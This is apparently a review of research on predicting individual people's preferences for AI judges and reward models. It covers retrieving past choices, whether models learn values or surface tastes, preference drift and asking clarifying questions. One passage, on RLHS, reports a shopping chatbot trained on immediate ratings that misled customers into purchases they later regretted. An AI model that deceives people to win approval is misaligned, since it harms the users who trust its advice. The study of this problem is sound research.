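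In one example of this interference, the stored preference described someone who liked a lively home and often organised small reunions. The person then asked for Valentine's Day gifts for a moody cat. Without the stored preference, words such as "reunion" and "lively" had almost no chance of appearing in the model's answer. With it, their probabilities rose sharply, and the suggestions became more like party plans. Feng and colleagues attribute this to language models' general tendency to reuse words and styles from their prompts. Their analysis covers only one case, and they hand-picked the words they measured.

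A judge only picks between two finished answers, so the effect may differ. If one answer suggests a scratching post and the other a party for the cat, the stored preference could lead the judge to choose the party. An unrelated past choice could have the same effect.

Similarity search is a weak safeguard. Feng and colleagues also used the similarity between the question and the preference to predict how much effect the preference should have. Their predictions were right 36% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three options. A record can be close in topic and still be harmful. For example, someone who asks for music to fall asleep to probably doesn't want the strong rhythms they usually enjoy.

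### Short histories leave little to select

Most results on preference pairs provide little evidence about how to select examples, because the histories are short. The median Arena user in PersonalRewardBench has only about five past choices to show, so similarity search and random selection would return the same five.

The overlap between randomly chosen examples and the most similar ones shrinks as histories grow. If a judge receives five examples from a history of n records, a random set shares an average of 25/n examples with the most similar set. That is 1.7 examples for 15 records, which is typical of PRISM, and 0.25 for 100 records. In PRISM, a search that compares only opening prompts effectively chooses among three or four conversations.

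In *EpiPersona*, Zhang and colleagues tested similarity search with different numbers of examples. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy on Arena was 59.7% with the most similar choice and 62.4% with the five most similar. The difference is within the margin of error, but it doesn't suggest that the most similar choice contains most of the useful information. Many of these users had no more than five past choices to draw on.

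Small gains are also hard to detect on Arena, where the margin of error is about four points. PURPLE's improvements on LaMP were mostly one to three points, so a better selector could produce the same gain on Arena and appear to make no difference.

### Showing the whole history

If a person's history is short, the simplest method is to put all of it in the prompt. The answers in PRISM are about 50 words long, so the median record of 22 pairs comes to roughly 3,000 words, which current models can easily read. Similarity search should have to beat both this method and a judge with no examples.

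The evidence is mixed on whether models do better with more of a person's history. In *CoPA* (2026), a benchmark for personalised question answering, using the full history gave the largest gains, at a higher cost per answer. In Hwang and colleagues' survey experiment, using only the most similar opinions scored up to three points higher than using the full list. Raising the number of records from 5 to 10 or 15 slightly lowered PURPLE's results on tweets. The histories in *CUPID* averaged only about 8,200 tokens (the word pieces that models process), but models still did far better when given only the relevant conversations. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain why irrelevant records do harm.

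*EXACT* compares its own method with a whole-history prompt, which contains up to 200 past pairs and is cut off at 20,000 characters. On PRISM, with three small models, the whole-history prompt reached 55% to 59% accuracy and *EXACT*'s method reached 66% to 67%. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because *EXACT*'s method also adds three attributes, while the whole-history prompt contains only raw choices. The researchers also shuffled each person's pairs before dividing them into past choices and test questions. Several PRISM pairs can share a prompt, so the most similar past prompt was probably sometimes the test prompt itself. That makes similarity search look more useful than it would be for a new question.

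### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair test would use the same people, the same judge and the same test questions throughout, and would change only the past choices in the prompt. It would compare:

- no past choices;
- five random choices;
- the five most recent choices;
- the five most similar choices;
- five choices picked by a selector trained on other people's histories;
- the whole history.

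Each person would need at least 100 past choices on varied subjects, so that the sets of five were clearly different. The researchers would put all the pairs from one conversation in either the past choices or the test questions, not both. They would also report separate results for test questions that closely resembled a past choice and those that didn't.

The test would need to be large. If two ways of selecting examples led the judge to different verdicts on 20% of the pairs, researchers would need about 3,900 independent test pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 20 test choices from each of 200 people, and somewhat more in practice because one person's choices aren't independent. The dataset of choices between summaries that *EXACT* used contains more than 64,000 comparisons and might supply enough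 long histories, but for only one kind of task.

If similar choices beat both random and recent ones, even on questions unlike most of the history, that would be good support for the basic assumption behind retrieval. If they did better only on familiar questions, that would suggest using similarity when there is a close match and another method otherwise. If the trained selector did better still, similarity would be a useful but imperfect way to find the choices that help. If the whole history did best, the only reason to select examples would be to save money and time.

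## Whether the model learns the person from the examples

Finding good examples helps only if the judge learns the person's preferences from them, and higher accuracy doesn't prove that it has. Suppose a judge correctly predicts 55% of Ana's choices with no examples and 60% with four. The examples may have shown that she likes concise answers. They may also have shown the judge what kind of comparison to make or how to format its reply, which Ben's choices would have shown just as well.

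Examples also show a model which labels are common. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, people could choose either answer or "Neutral". When comparing answers for harmlessness, people chose Neutral 44% of the time, while the generic judges chose it 1% to 2% of the time. With examples in the prompt, the same models chose it 10% to 20% of the time. A judge can become more accurate just by learning that Neutral is a common verdict.

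### Simulating 32 annotators

The *PERSONAJUDGE* experiment used 32 professional annotators. There were two tasks, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot answers and choosing the more harmless one. Each task had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both, and each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, which makes 4,200 judgements. The researchers used 40 of each annotator's judgements as a pool of possible demonstrations and the other 60 as the test. They varied three things:

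- the kind of demonstration, which was the judgement alone, the judgement with a log of mouse movements and clicks, the judgement with the annotator's spoken reasons, or all of these together;
- the number of demonstrations (1, 2, 4 or 8);
- the model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 or Amazon Nova Premier).

The system picked examples at random instead of searching for similar ones, and balanced their labels. When it predicted whether the annotator had any preference, half of the examples were Neutral. When it predicted which answer they preferred, half favoured each side. This balancing hides how often the annotator chose each label, because someone who rarely chose Neutral would have the same mix in their prompts as someone who nearly always did.

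| Information in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations (generic judge) | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Demonstrations, average of all 64 combinations | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Judgements only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and mouse log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgements, mouse log and spoken reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| 1 demonstration | 44.4% | 49.1% |
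| 2 demonstrations | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| 4 demonstrations | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 8 demonstrations | 50.3% | 51.9% |

With three labels, random guessing has an accuracy of 33%. Demonstrations raised average accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. Accuracy was slightly lower with one demonstration than with none, and going from four to eight made almost no difference.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight demonstrations and spoken reasons had the best result on harmlessness, 58.1%, which is 9.9 points above the same model without demonstrations. On helpfulness, this combination gained 5.8 points. But among 64 combinations, a few will do well by luck. After correction for the number of comparisons, only three of the 64 differences from the generic judge remained statistically significant on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

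They also drew each set of examples only once, and the draw may matter a lot. One annotator's average accuracy on harmlessness was 20% with one example, 55% with two, 41% with four and 61% with eight.

### Another person's examples

To find out how much of the gain was specific to the person, the researchers also predicted each annotator's judgements from other annotators' examples. The annotator's own examples did better by 2.8 points on harmlessness (47.7% against 45.0%) and by 4.4 points on helpfulness (51.5% against 47.1%). The model, task, format and number of examples were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. The researchers had also assigned conversations to annotators at random, so an annotator's own examples weren't systematically closer in subject to the test questions.

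Judges shown other people's examples did not clearly outperform the generic judge. This suggests that the judges learned little about the task in general from examples, although the researchers could run this comparison on only 84% of the test judgements.

| Demonstrations | Harmlessness: own | Harmlessness: others' | Helpfulness: own | Helpfulness: others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
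| 2 | 47.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

On harmlessness, the lead grows from nothing to about four points as examples are added, as expected if the judge gradually learns about the person. On helpfulness, it is already four points with one example and hardly changes after that, which is harder to explain. One possible cause is an exception in the procedure. Two of the helpfulness annotators almost never chose Neutral, so for them the system skipped the first round and always predicted a preference. This used a fact about the two people that wasn't in their examples, which gave these predictions an advantage over those made from other people's examples. The exception can't explain the whole lead, because predictions for 20 of the 21 annotators were better with their own examples.

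### Disagreeing with the majority

Three annotators judged every pair, so the researchers could identify cases where one disagreed with the majority. These made up 20% of judgements on harmlessness and 23% on helpfulness. When shown the dissenting annotator's own examples, the judge gave that annotator's exact label in 36.7% of these cases for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. A system that always predicted the majority verdict would get all of them wrong, so the judge wasn't simply reproducing the group's opinion.

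This is weaker evidence of personalisation than it may seem, because a random guess among three labels would be right 33% of the time. When both the annotator and the judge departed from the majority label, the judge chose the annotator's label about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two remaining labels. Some of that lead may come from pairs where one of the two labels was more plausible regardless of who the annotator was.

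Although the individual signal was real, the judges did not reliably beat the simple rule of always guessing the person's most frequent past label. On average, they did 1.9 points worse than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Results for one harmlessness annotator show why such a count can do well. The generic judges matched this person's labels only 5% to 18% of the time, probably because the person usually chose Neutral and the judges almost never did. With demonstrations, average accuracy rose to between 40% and 63%, depending on the model. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose Neutral on one also tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73). Reluctance to take sides is a stable personal trait, but knowing about it doesn't help predict which of two answers someone will prefer.

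PersonalRewardBench has no Neutral label, so always guessing "First" scores 50% if the answers are in random order. A judge could still score well by learning a simple rule, such as choosing the longer answer.

### The value of recorded reasons

Spoken reasons supply some of the information that a preference pair leaves out. After judging the pairs, the annotators watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud. Adding these explanations raised accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness, though only the helpfulness gain was statistically significant. Pauses and clicks in the mouse log may show which part of an answer someone was reading, but not what they thought of it, and adding the log lowered accuracy on both tasks.

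Annotators took just under a minute to judge a pair and another four and a half to five minutes to explain the judgement, long enough to judge about five more pairs. But accuracy stopped rising after four demonstrations, so extra pairs picked at random might have added little. For a person who has already made several choices, one explained choice may help the model more than several unexplained ones.

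The reasons a person gives may not be the ones that led to the choice, because people can make up a justification afterwards. Part of the benefit also may not depend on who wrote the explanation, since a clear one from anyone could help a model compare answers.

### When a stranger's history changes the subject

Swapping histories between people is a less reliable test when they choose their own topics, as PRISM's participants did, because a stranger's history then differs in subject as well as in taste. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in LaMP's former news task, where a model assigns an article to one of 15 categories. The system compressed six of a person's past articles into eight vectors and gave these to a small language model.

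| History supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 79.4% |
| Other people's articles, matched on category and similar in text | 78.4% |
| None, with a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar person's | 75.8% |
| None, with the model trained on histories | 74.5% |
| A random person's | 69.2% |

Replacing a person's history with a random one lowered performance by 10.1 points. A model given the person's own history did only 2.3 points better than one trained to work without any, so most of the 10.1-point drop reflects harm from the mismatched history rather than personalisation. When Romanova and colleagues supplied only the six category labels, without the articles, the gap between the person's own history and a random one was still 86% as large.

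Showing the system a person's own history rather than a similar person's gave a lead of 3.2 points for people in its training data, but 0.65 points for new people, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A model trained on someone's records may partly recognise that person instead of learning from the history it is shown.

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) found clearer signs of individual information in LaMP's news and film tasks. The researchers computed a correction to the model from each person's history, then removed the part that reflected typical label patterns. The remainder still pointed towards better predictions on the same person's new items, more than corrections from random people or from people with matching labels did. This test measures the direction of a correction rather than a gain in accuracy, but it suggests that histories contain personal information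 that current methods may not fully use.

### Shuffling and reversing the choices

Another kind of test keeps the items in a person's history and changes only the ratings. Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, shuffled the ratings within each history. If someone gave one coat a 5 and another a 2, the shuffled version might swap them. The shuffled history contains the same items and the same number of high and low ratings, so a model that has learned only how generously the person rates should do equally well with either version.

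On ratings of coats, shuffling raised the average error on a five-point scale by 0.14 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 0.21 for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Both models had therefore used the link between items and ratings, though that link may partly reflect coats that most people like. On films, the increases were 0.02 and 0.03, too small to be conclusive. Predicting the person's median past rating for every film gave an average error of 0.82, lower than the roughly 0.92 for Phi-4 and 0.94 for Qwen. For the annotators who often chose Neutral, predictions based on a simple habit were also as accurate as a language model's, or more so.

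*Using Context Is Not Enough* applies a harsher version of this test to preference pairs. The researchers trained reward models to read a person's past pairs, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those pairs. The swapped labels implied the opposite tastes, but only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed.

The models did use the examples. On one dataset, adding them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% for a Qwen model and from 50% to almost 100% for a Llama model. The researchers suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the person had asked before. Rewording the prompt didn't help.

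A model that had learned the person's tastes perfectly would still make some of the same predictions after the swap, because people with opposite tastes can agree that one answer is better. The 14% should therefore be compared with how often the correct prediction would change, not with 100%.

The paper's own remedy makes the labels harder to overlook. For each past pair, it makes a small change to some of the model's parameters:

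W_new = W_old + η v (k⁺)ᵀ − η v (k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with higher scores, and η sets the size of the change. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the change, so a choice and its opposite can't affect the model in the same way. The method was up to 5.85 points more accurate than the best earlier methods.

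*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, a 2025 workshop paper, builds this idea into the test data. Either answer to a question can be the right one, depending on the feedback history in the prompt. For the question about gravity, the right choice would be the answer in plain sentences when the prompt contains Ana's history, and the answer with the bear when it contains Ben's. A model that chose the same answer both times would be right only once, however good it was at recognising quality or popular taste.

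In this synthetic test, models without further training used the history poorly when judging and writing answers. Small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning, which the researchers concluded was almost necessary. This fits the weak gains in *PERSONAJUDGE*, which prompted its judges without training them.

### Training a model to reason about the history

In *PrLM*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about retrieved records before it writes. The model made four attempts at each request. Each attempt earned a reward for matching the text the person wrote, and smaller rewards for including a reasoning step and for appearing personalised. The table shows how much the model's words overlapped with the person's own on three LaMP tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

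| Model and history | Headlines | Paper titles | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no history | 1.3 | 25.2 | 26.8 |
| Untrained, five similar records | 9.7 | 30.2 | 32.5 |
| Trained, no history | 3.2 | 34.4 | 34.5 |
| Trained, five similar records | 12.0 | 36.7 | 36.0 |

The trained model did best on all three tasks, but much of its improvement didn't come from information about the person. On titles and tweets, it did better with no history than the untrained model did with five similar records. Training also reduced the benefit of the history, from 5.0 to 2.4 points on titles and from 5.6 to 1.5 on tweets. The untrained model had probably used the records partly to learn what a title or a tweet looks like. Headlines were the only task where the history helped as much after training as before.

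The personalisation reward has a similar weakness. The second model that produces it receives the request and the new text but not the person's history, so it can't check whether the text suits that person. Zhang and colleagues trained it only to tell text written with a person's history from text written without one. Including this reward still improved the results by one to two points. After training, the main model kept improving as it received more of a person's records, whereas the untrained model got worse when it received too many.

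*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used meta-learning to train a model to adapt to a person from a few examples. The training data contained more than a million choices by simulated users. To keep each simulated user consistent, the researchers added details to any persona too vague to determine a choice. The model can also describe the user first and then use that description in its answer.

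Simulated users preferred the resulting answers to those of an unpersonalised model 87% of the time, and real people did so 70% of the time. The result with real people is encouraging because the training choices came from simulated users. However, it concerns writing answers rather than predicting preferences, and the personalised model may have won partly because its answers were better in general. A stricter test would compare its answers with ones written using another person's choices.

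### Results from newer models

All four judge models in *PERSONAJUDGE* are much weaker than current ones, and *PrLM* and Gupta's audit used small models. Stronger models may infer more from the same examples. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark based on shopping histories, provides some evidence on this. It used GPT-5.2 to turn each history into a list of explicit preferences, then had three models predict the shopper's choice from either the list or the raw history.

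| Correct predictions from | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw history | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.4% |
| The list of preferences | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.3% |

The two weaker models did slightly better when the preferences were spelled out, while GPT-5.2 did equally well with the raw history alone, perhaps because it could infer the preferences from it. But the differences are small for a test of 500 shopping sessions, and GPT-5.2 was only about two points better than the others with the raw histories. Giving the models 240 records instead of 60 didn't improve their predictions.

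Choosing a product is also a different task from choosing between two answers. The most useful next experiment would repeat the swap between annotators with current models, using annotators whose tastes clearly differ and giving them no Neutral option.

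## Whether values or surface tastes get through

A model that learns from a person's past choices can pick up their surface tastes instead of their values. A value is something a person cares about on reflection, such as honesty or fairness, and it matters in many kinds of situation. A surface taste is a liking for an outward feature, such as short answers or a formal tone. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) bases this distinction on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work. Surface tastes are things people simply want, while values are things they want to want.

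In their example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even when that means waiting longer for an appointment. All of these doctors happen to be family doctors. An assistant that has learned that the patient values having a say in their own treatment would recommend any doctor who explains things well. An assistant that has learned only that the patient chooses family doctors would recommend more of them, including those who explain very little, and could steer the patient away from a specialist who would suit them better.

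### The Deep Value Benchmark

Ashkinaze and colleagues deliberately created such coincidences. They used 11 values, including honesty, avoiding harm and respect for tradition, and 20 surface features, such as whether the form of address was formal or informal. They chose features that crowdworkers rated as shallow, relevant to many situations and about equally attractive in either version.

Each simulated user has one fixed preference. For example, a user choosing legal software might care more about avoiding harm than about correcting past errors. In every past choice, the option that avoids harm also sends frequent updates, and the option that corrects errors sends few. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 of these choices. It then has to predict which option the user would pick when the pairing is reversed, so that the option that avoids harm sends few updates and the other sends many.

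value-following rate = predictions that match the value / all predictions

A model that always followed the value would score 1, and one that always followed the surface feature would score 0. Guessing would give 0.5.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta averaged 0.30, so they followed the surface feature about 70% of the time. Scores ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family, though they did better in two of the five comparisons. All nine are much weaker than current models.

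| Condition | Value-following rate |
|---|---|
| 5 past choices | 0.31 |
| 20 past choices | 0.30 |
| 40 past choices | 0.30 |
| Instruction to follow underlying values | 0.33 |
| Instruction to reason before answering | 0.25 |

Giving the models more examples made almost no difference. Telling them to put the user's underlying values first helped a little, but the rate stayed well below 0.5. Asking them to reason before answering lowered the rate, and their explanations often mentioned the surface features. The rate also varied by value and was highest for tradition (0.51) and concern for everyone's welfare (0.42).

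### Why more of the same choices can't help

Because the pairing is perfect, the past choices fit both explanations equally well. Bayes' rule shows what follows:

odds after = odds before × P(choices | value) / P(choices | surface taste)

When the value and the surface feature always occur together in the examples, both explanations make the person's choices equally probable. Even an ideal reasoner would learn no more about which feature mattered from 40 choices than from 5. The score of 0.30 therefore shows which explanation the models favor by default, and doesn't show that they can't learn values.

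That default isn't always a mistake, because values, as Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge, are subtler than surface features and don't always guide choices. None of their three experiments with people included the main task, so there is no human score for comparison.

A few choices in which the value and the surface feature conflict would quickly change the odds between the two explanations. Suppose a judge initially gives the value explanation a 30% chance. Suppose also that in these conflicts, someone who cares about the value picks the option that fits it 90% of the time, while someone who cares about the surface feature picks that option 10% of the time. A single choice in favour of the value multiplies the odds by 9, which raises the probability from 30% to 79%. A second raises it to 97%. The benchmark never puts such choices in the prompt, so it doesn't test whether models would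 use them.

In another of the paper's tests, the researchers told the models outright that a user preferred one value to another, without showing any past choices. The models picked the matching option 95% of the time, and people given the same task did so 91% of the time. Models can evidently apply a value once they know it, so the harder step seems to be finding it in a list of choices. But nothing in this test suggested that the user also cared about the surface feature, so it doesn't show that models would follow a known value over a competing taste.

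### How similarity search may tighten the pairing

Similarity search may make these coincidences harder to detect, though this is an inference because Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test retrieval. Past choices on the same topic are likely to share other features too. If the patient asks about a heart problem, the most similar records will probably be earlier choices of doctor, and in all of those the doctor who explained things was also a family doctor. The choice that separates explaining things from being a family doctor might concern an accountant who explained a tax bill at length. A search by topic would rank that choice low, as it did Ana's medical choice.

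Suppose the patient has 20 past choices, and 4 of them, none about choosing a doctor, separate the value from the surface feature. Five choices picked at random would include at least one of those four 72% of the time. A search that returned only choices of doctor would include none of them.

Similarity could also help. If the patient had once chosen between two family doctors, only one of whom explained things, the doctors' specialty couldn't account for the choice. Close matches are useful when both options share the surface feature, but misleading when the feature varies together with the value. Researchers could test which case is more common by adding a few choices to each history in the benchmark where the feature and the value don't vary together, then comparing similarity search with random selection.

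### Inferring values from what people say

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models infer a person's values from that person's own statements. The researchers used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, work and family. They turned the answers of about 93,000 people into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, a model read up to 200 of the person's statements and predicted their position on 39 other questions.

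| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, with nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, with demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, with 200 statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer in the survey | 65.0% |
| The answer of the most similar respondent | 69.8% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| A trained 8-billion-parameter model, with 200 statements | 74.7% |

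The statements clearly helped GPT-4o, and the first 50 provided most of the gain (60.6%). But even with 200 statements, it did slightly worse than a rule that gives everyone the most common answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten untrained models, also scored just below that rule, at 64.7%.

People's answers contained usable information about their individual values. A small model trained on other people's answers beat guessing the most common answer by almost ten points, so it must have learned more than what most people think. Comparing the person with similar respondents worked nearly as well, but it needed all the survey's respondents. When Jiang and colleagues limited that method to 1,600 respondents, its accuracy fell to 70.4%. Values therefore seem to form patterns across people, and the models of 2024 did not use those patterns well without training on other people's answers.

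Survey statements are unusually clear evidence of a person's values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried instead to infer values from ordinary conversation. Twenty people texted a chatbot over a month, and a language model used each person's messages to predict their answers to a 57-question values survey. On a six-point scale, its predictions matched the person's own answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time.

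Some of that agreement reflects values that nearly everyone holds. On independence of thought, 75% of the model's answers were within one point, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.01, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The highest corrected figure for any value was 0.48, for humility.

The model also took a participant's failure to mention a value as evidence that it mattered little to them. One participant had never mentioned national security, so the model rated its importance to them at 2, while they rated it at 5. The model also inferred a value from a meal, which is the opposite mistake to missing the value behind a choice of doctor. It rated another participant's interest in wealth at 2, partly because they had mentioned a cheap kebab, but their own answer was 5.

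### Values the answers never put to the test

A choice between answers can reveal a person's values only if the answers differ on those values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both answers are secular, the choice between them can't show which kind the person wanted.

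To find out how often this happens, the researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers written to represent different values. They then had 21 language models answer the same everyday prompts. People's choices ranged widely, from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. The models' answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive.

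When a model wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer with a traditional leaning. A person with seven recorded choices, the median in Arena's part of PersonalRewardBench, would see about one such set, even if every choice offered four answers.

PRISM has the same weakness, although its answers also come from 21 models. Standard training methods could not learn these broad differences in values from PRISM's answers. Tests on PRISM are therefore limited in what they can show about values, since much of the remaining variation may be in tone, detail or quality.

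Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". With these more varied answers, the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose to 60%, and training methods learned the differences much better. The researchers used this approach to collect a new dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons.

If none of a person's past choices reveal a particular value, a model can still guess it from their other values, as Jiang and colleagues' trained model did. But the guess depends on how values usually go together in other people. If most religious people in the data are conservative, for example, the model will wrongly guess that a religious liberal is conservative too.

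### Choices people regret

People sometimes choose an answer because it misleads them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot trained on immediate feedback from a simulated customer. Real participants shopped for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They talked to the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated its service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to keep or return the product.

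| Chatbot trained on | First rating (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so they did not reveal the difference. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase turned out.

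Liang and colleagues assigned the requirements, so their experiment shows that people can be misled about facts but doesn't measure how often they act against their own values. Factual mistakes still cause a similar problem for preference prediction, because a judge that perfectly predicted the first rating would reproduce the customer's mistake, and pairwise accuracy would count this as a success. A system could record a second rating once the outcome is known, but many chatbot answers, such as an explanation of gravity, have no clear outcome.

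### Preferences that change

A recorded choice can also go out of date. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described an experience they had planned, such as starting something new, and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same preferences again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events that took place, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may reflect inconsistent rating rather than the event.

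The researchers then built six-month conversation histories for 360 simulated users. In one example, a user enjoys discussing philosophy through Socratic questions. She then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but never says so. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to choose from five options the answer she would now want. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong options usually fitted the old preference.

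Across 25 models, an average of 29% of errors fell on the outdated option, and every model was above the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. However, accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so the models also had trouble with stable preferences. The benchmark is hard by design, because it keeps only questions that five models answered wrongly without the history.

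Retrieving only a few messages from the history made the problem worse. On questions about changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history, about 40% with the ten most similar messages and 42.8% with the ten most recent. The other four models tested this way also lost accuracy. A conversation about a promotion doesn't mention how the user likes to discuss philosophy, so its text doesn't resemble a new question about philosophy. Word matching found the conversation about the relevant event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%.

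Selecting more relevant conversations would not have solved this. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave two much newer models only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. When the models instead took notes on the relevant conversations before answering, they scored only 21.5% and 42%, even though they were told to record changed preferences.

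People did much better than the models on a related task. Three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, and a majority of them identified the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. So the history usually contained enough information to infer the new preference, but the models failed to do so.

Values should go out of date more slowly than tastes. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) notes that people's broad priorities generally change over years, but also reports that discussing dilemmas with a language model temporarily shifted them towards personal concerns. A choice recorded soon after such a conversation may reflect this temporary shift, and a system that gives recent choices more weight would exaggerate it.

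### Reasons, principles and questions

If the patient had said "I chose her because she explained the risks", that reason would have distinguished the value behind the choice from the doctor's specialty. Spoken reasons improved predictions in *PERSONAJUDGE*, and Zhang and colleagues' dataset includes written reasons for 44% of choices, so a larger test is possible. However, recorded reasons can't help with a value that none of the person's past choices involved, and if the person changes their mind, their earlier reasons go out of date along with their choices.

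People can state their principles before they have made a relevant choice. Yun and colleagues found that predicting from stated principles can work surprisingly well. They had a model answer questions in a participant's place, using either the participant's messages from one month or only 19 scores from the values survey. Participants then rated how much each answer sounded like them. Converted to a percentage scale, the ratings averaged 77% for answers based on messages and 73% for answers based on survey scores. But participants were judging both opinion and style, so tone may account for some of the rating for the message-based answers. A written value profile, like those Sorensen and colleagues tested, is another way to give a model explicit principles.

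In a pilot survey in Sri Lanka, *LKValues* (2026) found that many people rated "political freedom" as not very important when asked about it by name, but supported it more strongly when a question described a concrete situation. The researchers concluded that people were unfamiliar with the term rather than opposed to the value. Asking what someone would prefer in a particular case may therefore work better than asking them to rate an abstract word.

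A system can choose which case to ask about, such as whether the patient would rather see a specialist who explains everything or a family doctor in a hurry. In the earlier calculation, one answer favouring the specialist would raise the probability of the value explanation from 30% to 79%, while another 40 choices with the same pairing as the history would leave it unchanged. The system could also use such questions to test values that the history doesn't cover, or to check whether a new job has changed someone's preferences.

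Models don't always choose their questions well. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), four small models questioned simulated users with hidden preferences. In one case, a user who avoided spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary needs in its third question, while Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regional dishes and festivals and didn't ask about dietary needs until its fifth. Across all tasks, success rates ranged from 32% to 98% and tended to fall as the number of hidden preferences rose. The simulated users always answered truthfully and knew what they wanted, which makes the task easier than questioning real people.

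Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, use a mathematical rule to choose the questions. Their system, UserAlign, writes a pool of answers to one request and represents each answer y as a vector φ(y). It assumes that the person scores answers by θ · φ(y), where θ is an unknown vector of preferences, and keeps track of every θ that is still possible. It then repeats these steps:

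1. Find the answer that scores highest under the current best estimate of θ.
2. Find the rival that could beat it by the largest margin under any θ still possible.
3. Ask the person which of the two they prefer.
4. Rule out every θ that contradicts the reply.

The system stops when no rival could win by more than a small margin. It needs few questions because it assumes every reply is correct, but one careless reply can therefore rule out the person's true preferences. It would be safer to treat the values of θ that a reply contradicts as less likely rather than impossible, though this would take more questions. The vectors must also represent the qualities the person cares about. If φ(y) captures an answer's topic and style but not its frankness, the system can't learn that Ana values frankness, however many questions it asks.

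## How accurate the three approaches are on the same users

Three studies have used PersonalRewardBench to test ways of predicting individual choices, so their results come from the same collection of PRISM and Arena users. But the studies used different judges, prompts and training data, and one method's accuracy on Arena differs by 14 points between studies, so only comparisons within a single study are reasonably safe.

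### Similar past choices and written summaries

In *EpiPersona*, Zhang and colleagues compared PersonalLLM's similarity search with several written descriptions of the person, using two language models as judges. The table shows the percentage of choices each judge predicted correctly.

| Information given to the judge | PRISM: GPT-OSS-120B | PRISM: Llama 3.3 70B | Arena: GPT-OSS-120B | Arena: Llama 3.3 70B |
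|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 56.3 | 55.9 | 64.4 | 64.2 |
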